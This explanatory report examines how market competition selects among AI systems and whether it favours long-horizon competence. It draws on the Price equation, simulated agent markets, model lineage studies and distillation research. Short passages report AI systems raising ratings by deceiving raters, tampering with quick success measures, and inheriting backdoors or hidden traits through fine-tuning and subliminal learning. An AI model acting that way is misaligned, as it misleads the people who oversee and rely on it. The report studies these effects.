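# How fast market competition selects among AI systems, and for which traits

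## The question and the background it needs

Companies that develop AI models compete for customers. A model that gains users brings in money, so its developer tends to build the next one along similar lines, and rivals imitate it. Developers soon stop selling models that lose users. Over many rounds, this changes the mix of AI systems in use. This fits what biologists call selection, in which a population changes because some members last longer and leave more copies than others. How fast this happens and which traits it favours are open questions. A trait here means any measurable property of an AI system, such as its accuracy, price, speed or tendency to flatter users.

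The debate centres on long-horizon competence, which is skill at work whose success nobody can judge until long after the decisions are made. Examples include running a company for a decade and choosing which drug to develop. Developers have little to train a model on for such work because the results take years to arrive. Market competition might make up for this if buyers drop systems with poor long-run results. Or it might favour only what buyers can see at once, such as a low price or an agreeable answer.

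### From training run to withdrawal

A language model is a program that continues text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, the program predicts the next token (roughly a short word) across a very large body of text. A procedure called gradient descent measures the error of each batch of predictions, known as the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

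Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which teaches it to answer questions or follow instructions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Much of this work is piecemeal. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that, according to Mechanize, a firm that builds practice environments for such training, one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single failure noticed in a leading model.

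Most of the strongest models stay on their developers' servers, and customers send text to them and pay per token of input and output or by monthly subscription. Other models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters, run them and modify them. Both kinds can be copied exactly and almost for free, so one model can serve millions of people at once.

Developers update their models by releasing new versions, sometimes under the same product name, so a customer's results can change even if the customer didn't choose to switch. Eventually the developer announces a retirement date for the old model, stops serving it and directs customers to its successor. The time between a model's release and its replacement is its generation time. An open-weight model has no retirement date, because copies remain on other people's machines, but it also falls out of use.

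Buyers often compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Increasingly they buy agents, AI systems that finish a task by taking many steps and using tools such as a web browser. An agent is a model plus the instructions and software around it, so two firms can build quite different agents on the same model.

### What selection requires

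Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ in form and behaviour (variation). Different kinds of members survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation, or fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population evolves while all three conditions hold. Lewontin didn't specify a mechanism of inheritance, because a correlation between parent and offspring is enough, whether it comes from genes or culture. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection still occurs when one divides faster than the other.

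An AI system's fitness is how much its share of use, or its number of descendants, grows relative to the average. Heredity is the tendency of a successor or derivative to resemble the system it came from. A lineage is a series of systems, each built from or modeled on the one before.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has tidied up the conditions in ways that matter here. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness itself need not run in families. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation is taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's fertility from then on. Variation need not be random either, and biology draws no deep theoretical line between natural selection and a breeder's choice. So the conditions can hold for products that engineers design on purpose. (Dan Hendrycks has used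 similar conditions to argue that competition will favour selfish AI systems, a claim that belongs with the question of blind and directed selection.)

One of Godfrey-Smith's cases shows why the speed of reproduction matters. Every individual splits into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Both leave equal numbers of offspring per individual, but A multiplies by 2 each day and B by √2 (about 1.41), so in ten days one A becomes 1,024 and one B becomes 32. A developer that releases successors twice as often as a rival has the same kind of advantage, provided each release gains as much new use as each of the rival's.

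Selection also depends on which traits make a difference in a given environment. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules that an enzyme copies in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary type every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so resistance gave the mutant no advantage. Long-horizon competence could likewise be useful and heritable yet have no effect on a system's survival wherever buyers judge by something else. The next section quantifies this with the Price equation, a formula for the change in a population's average trait.

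### The claim that reality corrects capabilities but not values

The question about markets grew out of a dispute over AI safety. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Item 21 contrasts two kinds of fault in an AI. The first is a false belief. In Yudkowsky's phrase, reality "hits back" at it, because a false belief leads to false predictions, which increase the training loss, and gradient descent then corrects the belief. Since the world has only one structure, corrections on many different tasks push towards the same answers.

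A wrong goal isn't corrected in the same way. Many goals produce the same behaviour on the cases that trainers check, and no prediction fails because an AI has one of these goals rather than another. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment (agreement with the designers' aims). An AI's skills carry over to situations unlike its training, but its alignment may not.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the same case that year using the image of a well. He argued that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so different systems slide towards similar capabilities. Their goals remain a free parameter, with no comparable well pulling them towards human purposes. Both writers use human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced a species that reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering,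 and that invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

That is a single case, and people read it differently. Ramana Kumar collected arguments on both sides in *Will Capabilities Generalise More*, and remarked that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had argued the point in much detail. One argument against them is that trainers also use data on human preferences, so training penalises unwanted behaviour much as it penalises false predictions. A commenter replied that human ratings are only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and that an AI can raise its ratings by deceiving the raters. Another doubted the lesson from evolution, because humans still pursue food, status, sex and children, which natural selection could act on directly. If so, the question for a market is what it acts on directly, which may well be a proxy for what the buyer wants.

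### Where feedback is slow

Even on Yudkowsky's account, reality corrects a bad plan only if somebody finds out how the plan went. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, separates two kinds of work by how soon someone can judge the result. People can grade a piece of software, a bridge design or a scientific paper on its own merits soon after it is finished, but nobody can assess the strategy of a company or a country with confidence until its leaders have carried it out. Goals that someone can grade quickly also suit AI training much better, so Barak and Edelman expect AI engineers to be far more useful than AI chief executives.

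*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* also makes a stronger but shakier claim, that the world is so chaotic that very elaborate long-range plans bring little benefit, no matter who makes them. In the discussion under a second copy of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy objected that resources and technology can keep growing over long periods, so distant outcomes need not become unpredictable. Another comment described how training might come to favor longer-term results. If AI systems learn to tamper with quick measures of success, their trainers have a reason to judge them on later ones, and this could happen in parallel across an economy.

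The point about slow feedback still holds despite the objection about chaos, and it matters more now that training relies on tasks with checkable answers. An article from Microsoft gives particle physics as an example. Models can already suggest experiments, but each one needs expert labour and very expensive equipment, and published papers are the only convenient way to feed the results back into a model.

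Reed goes further and argues that for most economic tasks the necessary data do not exist. The internet is full of writing about how to negotiate or run a firm, but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Training on such text is like teaching a chess program from commentary without any games. Reed thinks simulation cannot fill the gap, because the missing facts include the preferences of customers who have not yet seen the product, and only wide use in the real economy would reveal such facts. Reed admits that part of this is guesswork, and much of the support comes from analogies with board games. If the argument is right, it helps both sides, because laboratories lack feedback on most long-horizon work and markets would supply it.

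### The market as the source of correction

Reed has in mind companies that gather results from customers and train on them. The reply to the critics that matters here does not require such training. Even if a single system gets almost no usable feedback on long-horizon decisions, competition could still select among the whole population of systems. One firm that follows an AI's ten-year plan gets one result, which depends a good deal on luck, but thousands of firms that use rival systems get thousands of results. Suppose plans from one system succeed 52% of the time and plans from another 50%. After about 5,000 independent results for each, the gap is twice its standard error, and buyers who compared results could begin to tell the two systems apart. They would gradually switch to the better one, and its developer would build on it, even though no training run had received the data.

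The idea that markets can select good policies that nobody understood is older than AI. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, responded to economists who assumed that firms maximize profit. Alchian argued that under uncertainty, no firm can know which action will do that, but the market still selects the firms that make a profit, whatever the reason, and removes those that make losses. In one example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where traffic will continue, even though no traveller planned it. In another example, wages rise and every businessman insists that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm ends up using less labour. Blume and Easley's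 (2007) dictionary entry, *Market Competition and Selection*, opens with Alchian's words.

Alchian also explained how traits spread between firms. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and imperfect copying produces new variants. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to genetic heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. AI developers copy too, but they can reproduce a model exactly, whereas a firm can only approximate another firm's habits.

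Alchian's cautions apply wherever the argument is borrowed. Survival may be luck. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped once the winner of the first toss was no longer ahead, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years. A long record therefore proves little unless we know how many started. Learning by trial and error requires knowing whether a trial succeeded and how it compares with the alternatives, and a changing environment makes that comparison impossible. Markets avoid this problem because many things are tried at once, but Alchian expected new conditions to change which firms dominate only if those conditions lasted "very long".

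Alchian's test is realized profit, and a firm that plans badly for the long run eventually loses money. But an AI model can lose its users, or its developer can retire it, well before anyone knows how its advice turned out.

The market may also favour different traits than training does. Lewontin describes a fungus in which abnormal particles inside the cell reproduce faster than normal ones, while selection among whole organisms favours the normal type. Training selects among settings of one model's parameters, and the market selects among finished products, so a habit that scores well in training could still drive customers away, and one that scores poorly could attract them.

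### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the reply runs as follows.

1. AI systems vary, and successors inherit traits from the systems that came before them.
2. Replacement is fast, so many rounds of selection fit into a few years.
3. Outcomes are plentiful, because very many people and firms use the systems.
4. A system's survival depends on its long-run results.
5. Buyers or developers learn those results in time for them to affect which systems survive.

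If all five premises hold, competition should raise long-horizon competence even where no training run had feedback on it. But premises 2 and 5 conflict, because fast replacement gives selection more rounds while shortening the time in which a slow result can count for or against the system that produced it. In the example above, having 5,000 results removes much of the luck but doesn't shorten the ten-year wait. This report calls the time between an AI system's action and the moment when someone can judge the result the outcome delay.

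"How a round of selection changes a population" gives the arithmetic for the whole argument. "What varies among AI systems and what is passed on" tests premise 1, and "Whether the selection is blind or directed" covers how far people choose the inherited traits on purpose. "How fast the market replaces one model with another" has the market data on premise 2. "Which traits a buyer can observe" covers premise 3, because outcomes that no buyer sees can't affect purchases, however many there are. Contrary to premise 4, immediate approval, price and benchmark scores may each decide survival instead of long-run results, and each has its own section. "What long-horizon competence is, and whether it is rising" then examines whether the predicted effect has occurred. "Whether delayed results arrive in time to select" covers the delay in premise 5, and "How delayed results get back to buyers" covers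 ways around it, such as track records.

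## How a round of selection changes a population

The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. George Price worked it out at University College London and published a version for gene frequencies in *Selection and Covariance* (1970). The general version works for any population whose members someone can match to their predecessors, AI models included:

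$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is the trait and $w$ is the factor by which a model's use grows over the round. A bar marks an average weighted by each model's share of use. The covariance, Cov, is the average of $wz$ minus the product of the averages of $w$ and $z$, and it is positive when models with more of the trait grow faster. This selection term gives the change that comes only from shares moving between models. The other term, usually called the transmission term, averages $\Delta z$, the difference in the trait between a model and its successor, and gives more weight to models whose use has grown (E stands for the average).

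Price describes an example of selection without any transmission effect. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who start it and those who pass, even though nobody's IQ has changed.

Let $q$ and $q'$ be a model's share before and after the round, and let $z$ and $z'$ be the traits of the model and its successor. The change in the average trait is $\sum q'z' - \sum qz$. Adding and subtracting $\sum q'z$ splits this change into a selection term, $\sum (q'-q)z$, and a transmission term, $\sum q'(z'-z)$.

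The Price equation is only algebra, so it can't turn out false, and some critics dismiss it as a tautology. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is one but values it for separating selection from other causes of change. The transmission term includes all those other causes, which for AI models are things like retraining, fine-tuning, mistakes, and distillation (training one model, usually a smaller one, on another's outputs). The equation covers only one round. Following a second round requires new growth factors, which in a market change whenever a rival releases something better.

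### One round with three models

Suppose three coding models share a market, and customers can quickly see how often each model's code works (its accuracy). The table also gives each model a score for maintainability, or how easily programmers can change its code later.

| Model | Share before | Growth factor | Share after | Accuracy | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
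| B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.6 |

The average growth factor is 1.0, so total use stays the same and each model's new share is its old share times its growth factor. Average accuracy was 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.77. With the new shares it is 0.79, a rise of 0.02, so the average customer now gets more accurate code even though no model has improved. The covariance between growth factor and accuracy is also 0.02, because the average of their product is 0.79 and the product of their averages is 1.0 × 0.77 = 0.77.

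The average also changes when developers release successors. If C's developer replaces it with a cheaper version that scores 0.80, the transmission term is 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.03, and the average drops to 0.76, lower than at the start. If all three successors score 0.05 higher than the models they replace, the average rises to 0.84, but only 0.02 of the total gain of 0.07 comes from customers switching. For AI models the transmission term is probably large, because developers work hard to make each model better than the last. A rising average is therefore weak evidence that the market is selecting for the trait.

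Animal breeders use a related formula, R = h²S, where S is the change due to selection among the parents, h² is the heritability and R is the change in the offspring. If S is 0.02 and successors keep only half of their predecessors' differences from the average, the gain is 0.01. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, stresses that selection and the response to it are separate processes. Customers can favour a trait that successors don't inherit, in which case the next generation shows no gain. The next section covers how faithfully AI systems copy their predecessors.

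### Traits that nobody selected

Suppose no customer considers maintainability, because problems with it take months to appear. Average maintainability still falls, from 0.81 to 0.78. The covariance between growth and maintainability is −0.03 because the model with the most accurate code also writes the least maintainable code. Biologists call this a correlated response, in which an unselected trait changes because it is correlated with a selected one.

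Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to separate the two kinds of change. Their method is a regression that predicts fitness from several traits at once, and each coefficient estimates the effect of one trait with the others held constant. One of their data sets covered 94 bugs found on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 alive and 55 dead. Holsinger (2017) works through these data in *Selection on multiple characters*. Other things being equal, a larger thorax helped a bug survive, with a standardized coefficient of +0.58. But selection lowered average thorax size by 0.06 standard deviations. Bugs with large thoraxes tended to have long wings (a correlation of 0.71), and long wings reduced survival more than large thoraxes improved it (−0.74). The link with wing length alone offsets about 0.53 of the 0.58.

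The same could happen to long-horizon competence. Buyers might reward good long-run plans and still end up with worse ones, if the models that plan well also tend to be slow or expensive and buyers punish that more than they reward planning. But if models that do well on quick tasks also plan well, choosing models for quick tasks will improve planning without anyone checking it, and premise 4 of the argument for markets (that survival depends on long-run results) would matter less.

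The regression needs many more cases than traits. Fitted to the three models above, it gives growth = 4.2 − 1 × accuracy − 3 × maintainability, which would mean that customers slightly disliked accurate code and strongly disliked maintainable code. The fit is perfect but uninformative, because the equation has three parameters (two coefficients and a constant) and there are only three models. A real market has more models but also far more traits, so market shares alone often won't show which traits buyers are responding to.

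Traits with no link to anything under selection can drift, or change at random. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) bred very small language models, each of which writes out a program that trains its offspring. When selection acted on only part of that program, that part adapted and the rest drifted.

### A simulated market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues deliberately produced a correlated response, using two traits they already knew were linked, accuracy on sums and token use. Language models get more sums right when they write out the steps, which uses more tokens.

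Each population had 20 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task. A new agent inherited only a system prompt. The founding prompts were rewordings of one plain instruction to answer arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new five-digit numbers each round. The experimenters switched off extended thinking.

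Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each output token cost 1. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and the program replaced it with a variant of one of the five most profitable survivors, chosen at random. Claude created the variant by rewriting the survivor's prompt under a general instruction to vary it.

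Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control without money. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and randomly chosen parents supplied the new prompts. This keeps variation and heredity but removes the advantage for success, which isolates the effect of rewriting. In all three conditions, the agents had no memory or feedback, and nobody told them or the rewriting model about the payment rules, so they had no way to work out a strategy.

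Under these rules, to avoid losing money on average, an agent in the accuracy market must get 80% of its answers right, and an agent in the token market must use fewer than 100 tokens per answer. At the start, the average agent met neither standard. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
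| Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents from the leading lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The token market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, but accuracy collapsed. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral control (0.78), so the link comes from the model and not from selection. Even in the last round, the average agent in the token market used 60 more tokens than it could sustain, so it was still under pressure to write less.

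Accuracy also rose in the control, by 29 points, but with ten runs and a correction for multiple tests the rise isn't statistically significant. If the rise is real, it belongs in the transmission term. Claude may tend to write prompts that lead to more working even when asked only to vary a prompt, and some of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market could then come from rewriting instead of selection. The share is hard to estimate because the control replaced two agents per round and the accuracy market replaced only 0.74. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection, but they can't distinguish the rise in token use in the accuracy market from the control. The result is clearest in the token market, where selection moved both traits against the direction of the drift in the control.

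It also eliminated lineages fastest. In eight of its ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

The inherited prompts are in plain English, so anyone can read what evolved. Prompts from the accuracy market included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". Prompts from the token market included "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory".

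Pilgrim and colleagues describe the tasks, market rules and rewriting as simple and unrealistic. They used a single model and adjusted some settings, including the rewriting instruction and the population size, in a pilot. The agents didn't trade or communicate. The two markets differ in both the fine and the token charge, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Neither market priced both traits, which is probably the biggest gap between the experiment and ordinary commerce, where customers pay for tokens (at falling prices) and also complain about arithmetic errors. Pilgrim and colleagues similarly note that poorly performing agents are less likely to succeed where people verify the work, but that in some fields people can't or don't verify it. Long-horizon work often goes unverified, at least until the results arrive.

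### Sorting and cumulative adaptation

The three-model example shows sorting, in which the shares of existing variants change but no new ones appear. If the growth factors stayed the same for ten rounds, C would have 97% of the market. Average accuracy would reach 0.897 and could never pass C's score of 0.90, while maintainability would fall to 0.61. The gains shrink as C takes over because less variation remains to select from.

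In cumulative adaptation, each round also produces new variants of the systems that did best in the last one. Suppose that in each round C's developer releases two successors, one scoring 0.005 higher than its parent and one 0.005 lower, and only the better one survives. After ten rounds the line has reached 0.95, a score no model had at the start. The argument for markets depends on cumulative adaptation, because if no existing system plans well over ten years, sorting can only spread the least bad one.

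Pilgrim's experiment has some of both, but it replaced few agents. The token market replaced just under 50 per run, and the accuracy market replaced about 19, fewer than one for each of the 20 places. The final prompts can therefore be only a few rewrites away from a founder's on average, and sorting among the founders may explain much of the change.

A search that keeps partial successes is much faster than blind guessing. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) illustrates this with Richard Dawkins's example of a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters each and one correct phrase. Guessing the whole phrase at random takes an expected 26²³ tries, or about 10²⁵ years at one try per second. If each correct letter can be kept as it turns up, the expected number of tries falls to at most 23 × 26, or 598, which takes about ten minutes. Arthur's conditions for cumulative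 selection are random variation, different rates of persistence, and memory, meaning that a new state persists about as well as recent ones did. A population isn't necessary, so the process could also work on one product that a developer keeps modifying.

Accumulation breaks down if copying loses correct letters too often, because later gains then have nothing to build on. Above a certain error rate, the search is effectively random again. Accumulation also slows down if every intermediate step has to be viable. Arthur gives the example of changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, which takes longer if each step has to be an English word than if any string is allowed. Commercial AI is closer to the stricter version, since a model needs customers now even if it would lead to something excellent in three generations.

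Opening the lock quickly also depends on feedback about each letter. If the lock only showed whether the whole phrase was right, it would be impossible to keep the correct letters, and the wait would go back to 10²⁵ years. A ten-year business plan usually gives feedback somewhere between these two cases. Early sales figures or a missed deadline may indicate part of the outcome, but how well they predict the final result varies by task.

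Selection among models can build up a skill that no training example targets if feedback is quick and reliable. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example using tiny models trained to predict program code. Models inherited a training recipe, specifically the fraction of training code that kept its brackets. Selection favoured models that predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with shuffled brackets, although no training example was labelled as balanced or unbalanced. Over 25 generations, the average fraction rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Scores on the bracket test were about zero for models trained with no brackets and 0.78 for those trained with all of them.

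This gives some support to the central idea of the market argument, but under easy conditions. The recipe had a single setting between 0 and 1, and the test gave its result in every generation. The paper's mathematics also assumes that the tasks stay roughly the same and that a model's fitness doesn't depend on which rivals are present. According to the paper, these assumptions suit small laboratory populations better than commercial markets.

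A supply of new variants isn't guaranteed either. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid version, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the rewrites reused an earlier structure. A conventional method, which swaps in randomly generated pieces of code, didn't get stuck this way. If AI models do more of the work of designing their successors, they may keep producing variations on the same few designs. Human engineers and new training data could counter this.

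Small improvements are hard to detect, even with plenty of variants. In section 1's example, telling a 52% success rate from a 50% one took about 5,000 results for each system. Telling an accuracy of 0.905 from 0.900 with the same confidence takes about 28,000 answers from each model. An automatic checker can grade that many quickly, so these rounds can follow one another fast, unlike rounds that depend on the results of ten-year plans.

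## What varies among AI systems and what is passed on

The Price equation compares each member of a population with its successor, so anyone who applies it to AI must first decide what counts as a member. A member could be a set of weights (a model's parameters), an agent's instructions and tools, a family of models with a common base, a training recipe or a company. Lewontin's three conditions can hold for any of these, and for several at once.

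### One successor, five possible units

On 24 October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to its open-weight model Kimi K3. Moonshot's launch post describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the first stage of training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3.1 Pro uses the same base (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3 scores 55.95% and K3.1 Pro 61.2%.

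Suppose K3.1 Pro goes from 10% of the family's use to 90%, while the family's share of the market stays the same. The family's average score, weighted by use, rises by 0.8 × 5.25 = 4.2 points. If we count each set of weights as a member of the population, the whole rise is selection, because customers moved between two models that didn't change. If we count the family as a single member, the whole rise belongs in the transmission term.

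For a firm that runs a coding agent on K3, the agent may be the natural unit. The firm can replace K3 with K3.1 Pro and keep its instructions and tools, so the agent survives with one new part. Moonshot changed part of the training recipe, keeping the product of the first stage but reworking the reinforcement learning, which now covers hundreds of kinds of task together. Moonshot itself carries on as before, and even K3's weights survive on the machines of people who downloaded them.

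The unit of selection matters for long-horizon competence because some units last much longer than others. K3 will probably have lost its customers before anyone can judge a ten-year plan it wrote, but its developer, Moonshot, may still be in business and could gain or lose from the result. However, there are far fewer AI companies than models, and companies come and go slowly, which limits selection among companies.

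### Copying, fine-tuning and merging

An exact copy of a model's weights or of a system prompt keeps every trait, including those nobody knows about. Because exact copying adds no variation, it can spread a model but not improve it.

Copying is less reliable when a language model has to write out the instructions for its own offspring. Hintze followed one lineage of such models for three generations. In each generation, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error in the others was fatal. Hintze then added comments to the program, notes that the computer ignores, so that some errors could be harmless. A misspelled comment in one model appeared in all 20 of its offspring, and in all 20 offspring of one of those.

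Fine-tuning changes the weights but usually leaves most of what they encode intact. According to *Inherited Weights*, a paper from November 2026, a fine-tuned model gets most of its knowledge from its base, along with the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and the opinions and associations of the original training text. It can also inherit hidden faults, such as a backdoor (a planted response to a secret trigger). The base's licence also binds the new model.

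An experiment with metaphors suggests that a base model's tendencies can persist through light fine-tuning. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, yet the model tended to use one particular image for most of these topics. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training set. When the added metaphor used the model's usual image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it was outlandish, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it, and still described time as a river in 48% of answers. Teaching the model an outlandish image for time took five to seven copies of the example. Metaphors are very different from planning, and heavier training can change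 far more. Moonshot, for instance, deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (code that attacks a flaw in software) before releasing the weights.

Merging gives a model two or more parents. The simplest method averages the corresponding parameters of models that share a base model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compares merging to sexual reproduction and finds it much rarer than the other ways of deriving one model from another.

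### Family resemblance among two million models

Laufer and colleagues collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Many records name the parent model, so the researchers could draw family trees. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations. To compare two models, the researchers counted the terms in each one's metadata (tags for its licence, task, languages and so on), gave rare terms more weight, and scored how closely the weighted counts matched. They did the same with model cards, the documentation pages that accompany many models.

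Fine-tuned models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs, as expected if models inherit traits. But siblings (two fine-tunes of the same parent) were more alike than parent and child. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because a child differs from its parent by one set of errors and from its sibling by two. The children must have moved away from the parent in a similar direction.

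The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases in which one model was derived from another. The change was usually from a restrictive company licence, such as the one for Google's Gemma models, to a permissive one, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Base models tend to list many languages, while their descendants list one or a few, most often English. A parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

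Laufer and colleagues measured models' metadata and model cards, not their behaviour. A developer can relabel a model without changing how it works, and sibling models may look alike partly because the same software filled in their records. The drifts could reflect market demand or only the habits of people who upload models. The study is good evidence that developers build on one another's models on a large scale, but it doesn't show whether the descendants of a model that plans well also plan well.

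Newer work traces descent from the models themselves. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reduced the behaviour of each of 305 models to a short list of numbers, designed so that models with similar behaviour get similar lists. Comparing the lists revealed undocumented relationships between models. This is better evidence for premise 1, since descent could hardly be inferred from behaviour unless related models behaved alike. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tackles the harder problem of reconstructing the whole tree. Its method assumes that every fine-tuned model has exactly one parent and that no intermediate model is missing. Merging violates the first assumption, and the second is doubtful wherever developers publish only some of their versions.

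### Distillation and traits that nobody can see in the data

Distillation can pass traits between models that share no weights. A developer sends many prompts to a teacher model, collects the answers, usually throws out the bad ones, and fine-tunes a student model on the rest. Each training step makes the student slightly more likely to choose the same next token as the teacher. A developer who runs the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. The student learns what appears in the answers, including the teacher's reasoning steps, tone and mistakes. The student is often smaller than the teacher and therefore cheaper to run, which is an advantage when the market selects on price.

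Companies can distil their rivals' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines "adversarial distillation" as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. In a joint cybersecurity advisory from September 2026, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) allege that six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, distilled American models on a large scale and significantly shortened their development times as a result.

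Moonshot has attributed K3's gains to its own architecture, in a reply reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* by the commentator 佘 (2026). 佘 also points out that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences. This is weaker evidence for Moonshot's account than it looks, because K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights and would have kept anything K3 had learned from other companies' models.

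Distillation can also transmit a trait that the teacher's answers don't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) both describe the procedure. Experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, then give it an unrelated task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They remove any output that refers to the trait and fine-tune a student on the rest, typically about 10,000 examples. When asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", the student tends to choose cats more often than before, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

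According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect requires teacher and student to share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports only that the effect is most consistent when both come from the same model. One explanation is that an instruction to love cats works much like adding a fixed pattern to the teacher's internal activity, and that fine-tuning teaches the student a similar pattern. A student with a different base model would have its internal activity organized differently, so the same pattern might mean nothing there.

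The effect also varies with the model and the training method. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and it also occurs in some small open-weight ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Outsiders can't easily check this for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Inheritance is also inexact. For example, in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher with a favourite colour often became more likely to name a related colour.

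If hidden traits can pass only between models that share a base model, they should pass mainly within a model family, and distillation between rival companies should transmit mostly what the answers show. Good planning could still pass between companies, because a student can learn to write plans like its teacher's even if nobody knows why those plans are good. But the developer chooses the teacher, and has no particular reason to collect ten-year plans from one model rather than another until somebody finds out which plans worked.

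### How quickly rivals catch up

Training recipes can pass from one model to another without any weights. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters are closely related in this way, but Laufer and colleagues had to treat them as separate families because Hugging Face lists each as a base model. Developers can also use the same recipe on different base models. Fortier and colleagues studied one group of models built on Llama 3.1 and another that its developers trained from scratch, and both had gone through the same three stages of post-training. A company's training data and practice environments also outlast its individual models, so its successive models have something in common even when it starts again from random parameters.

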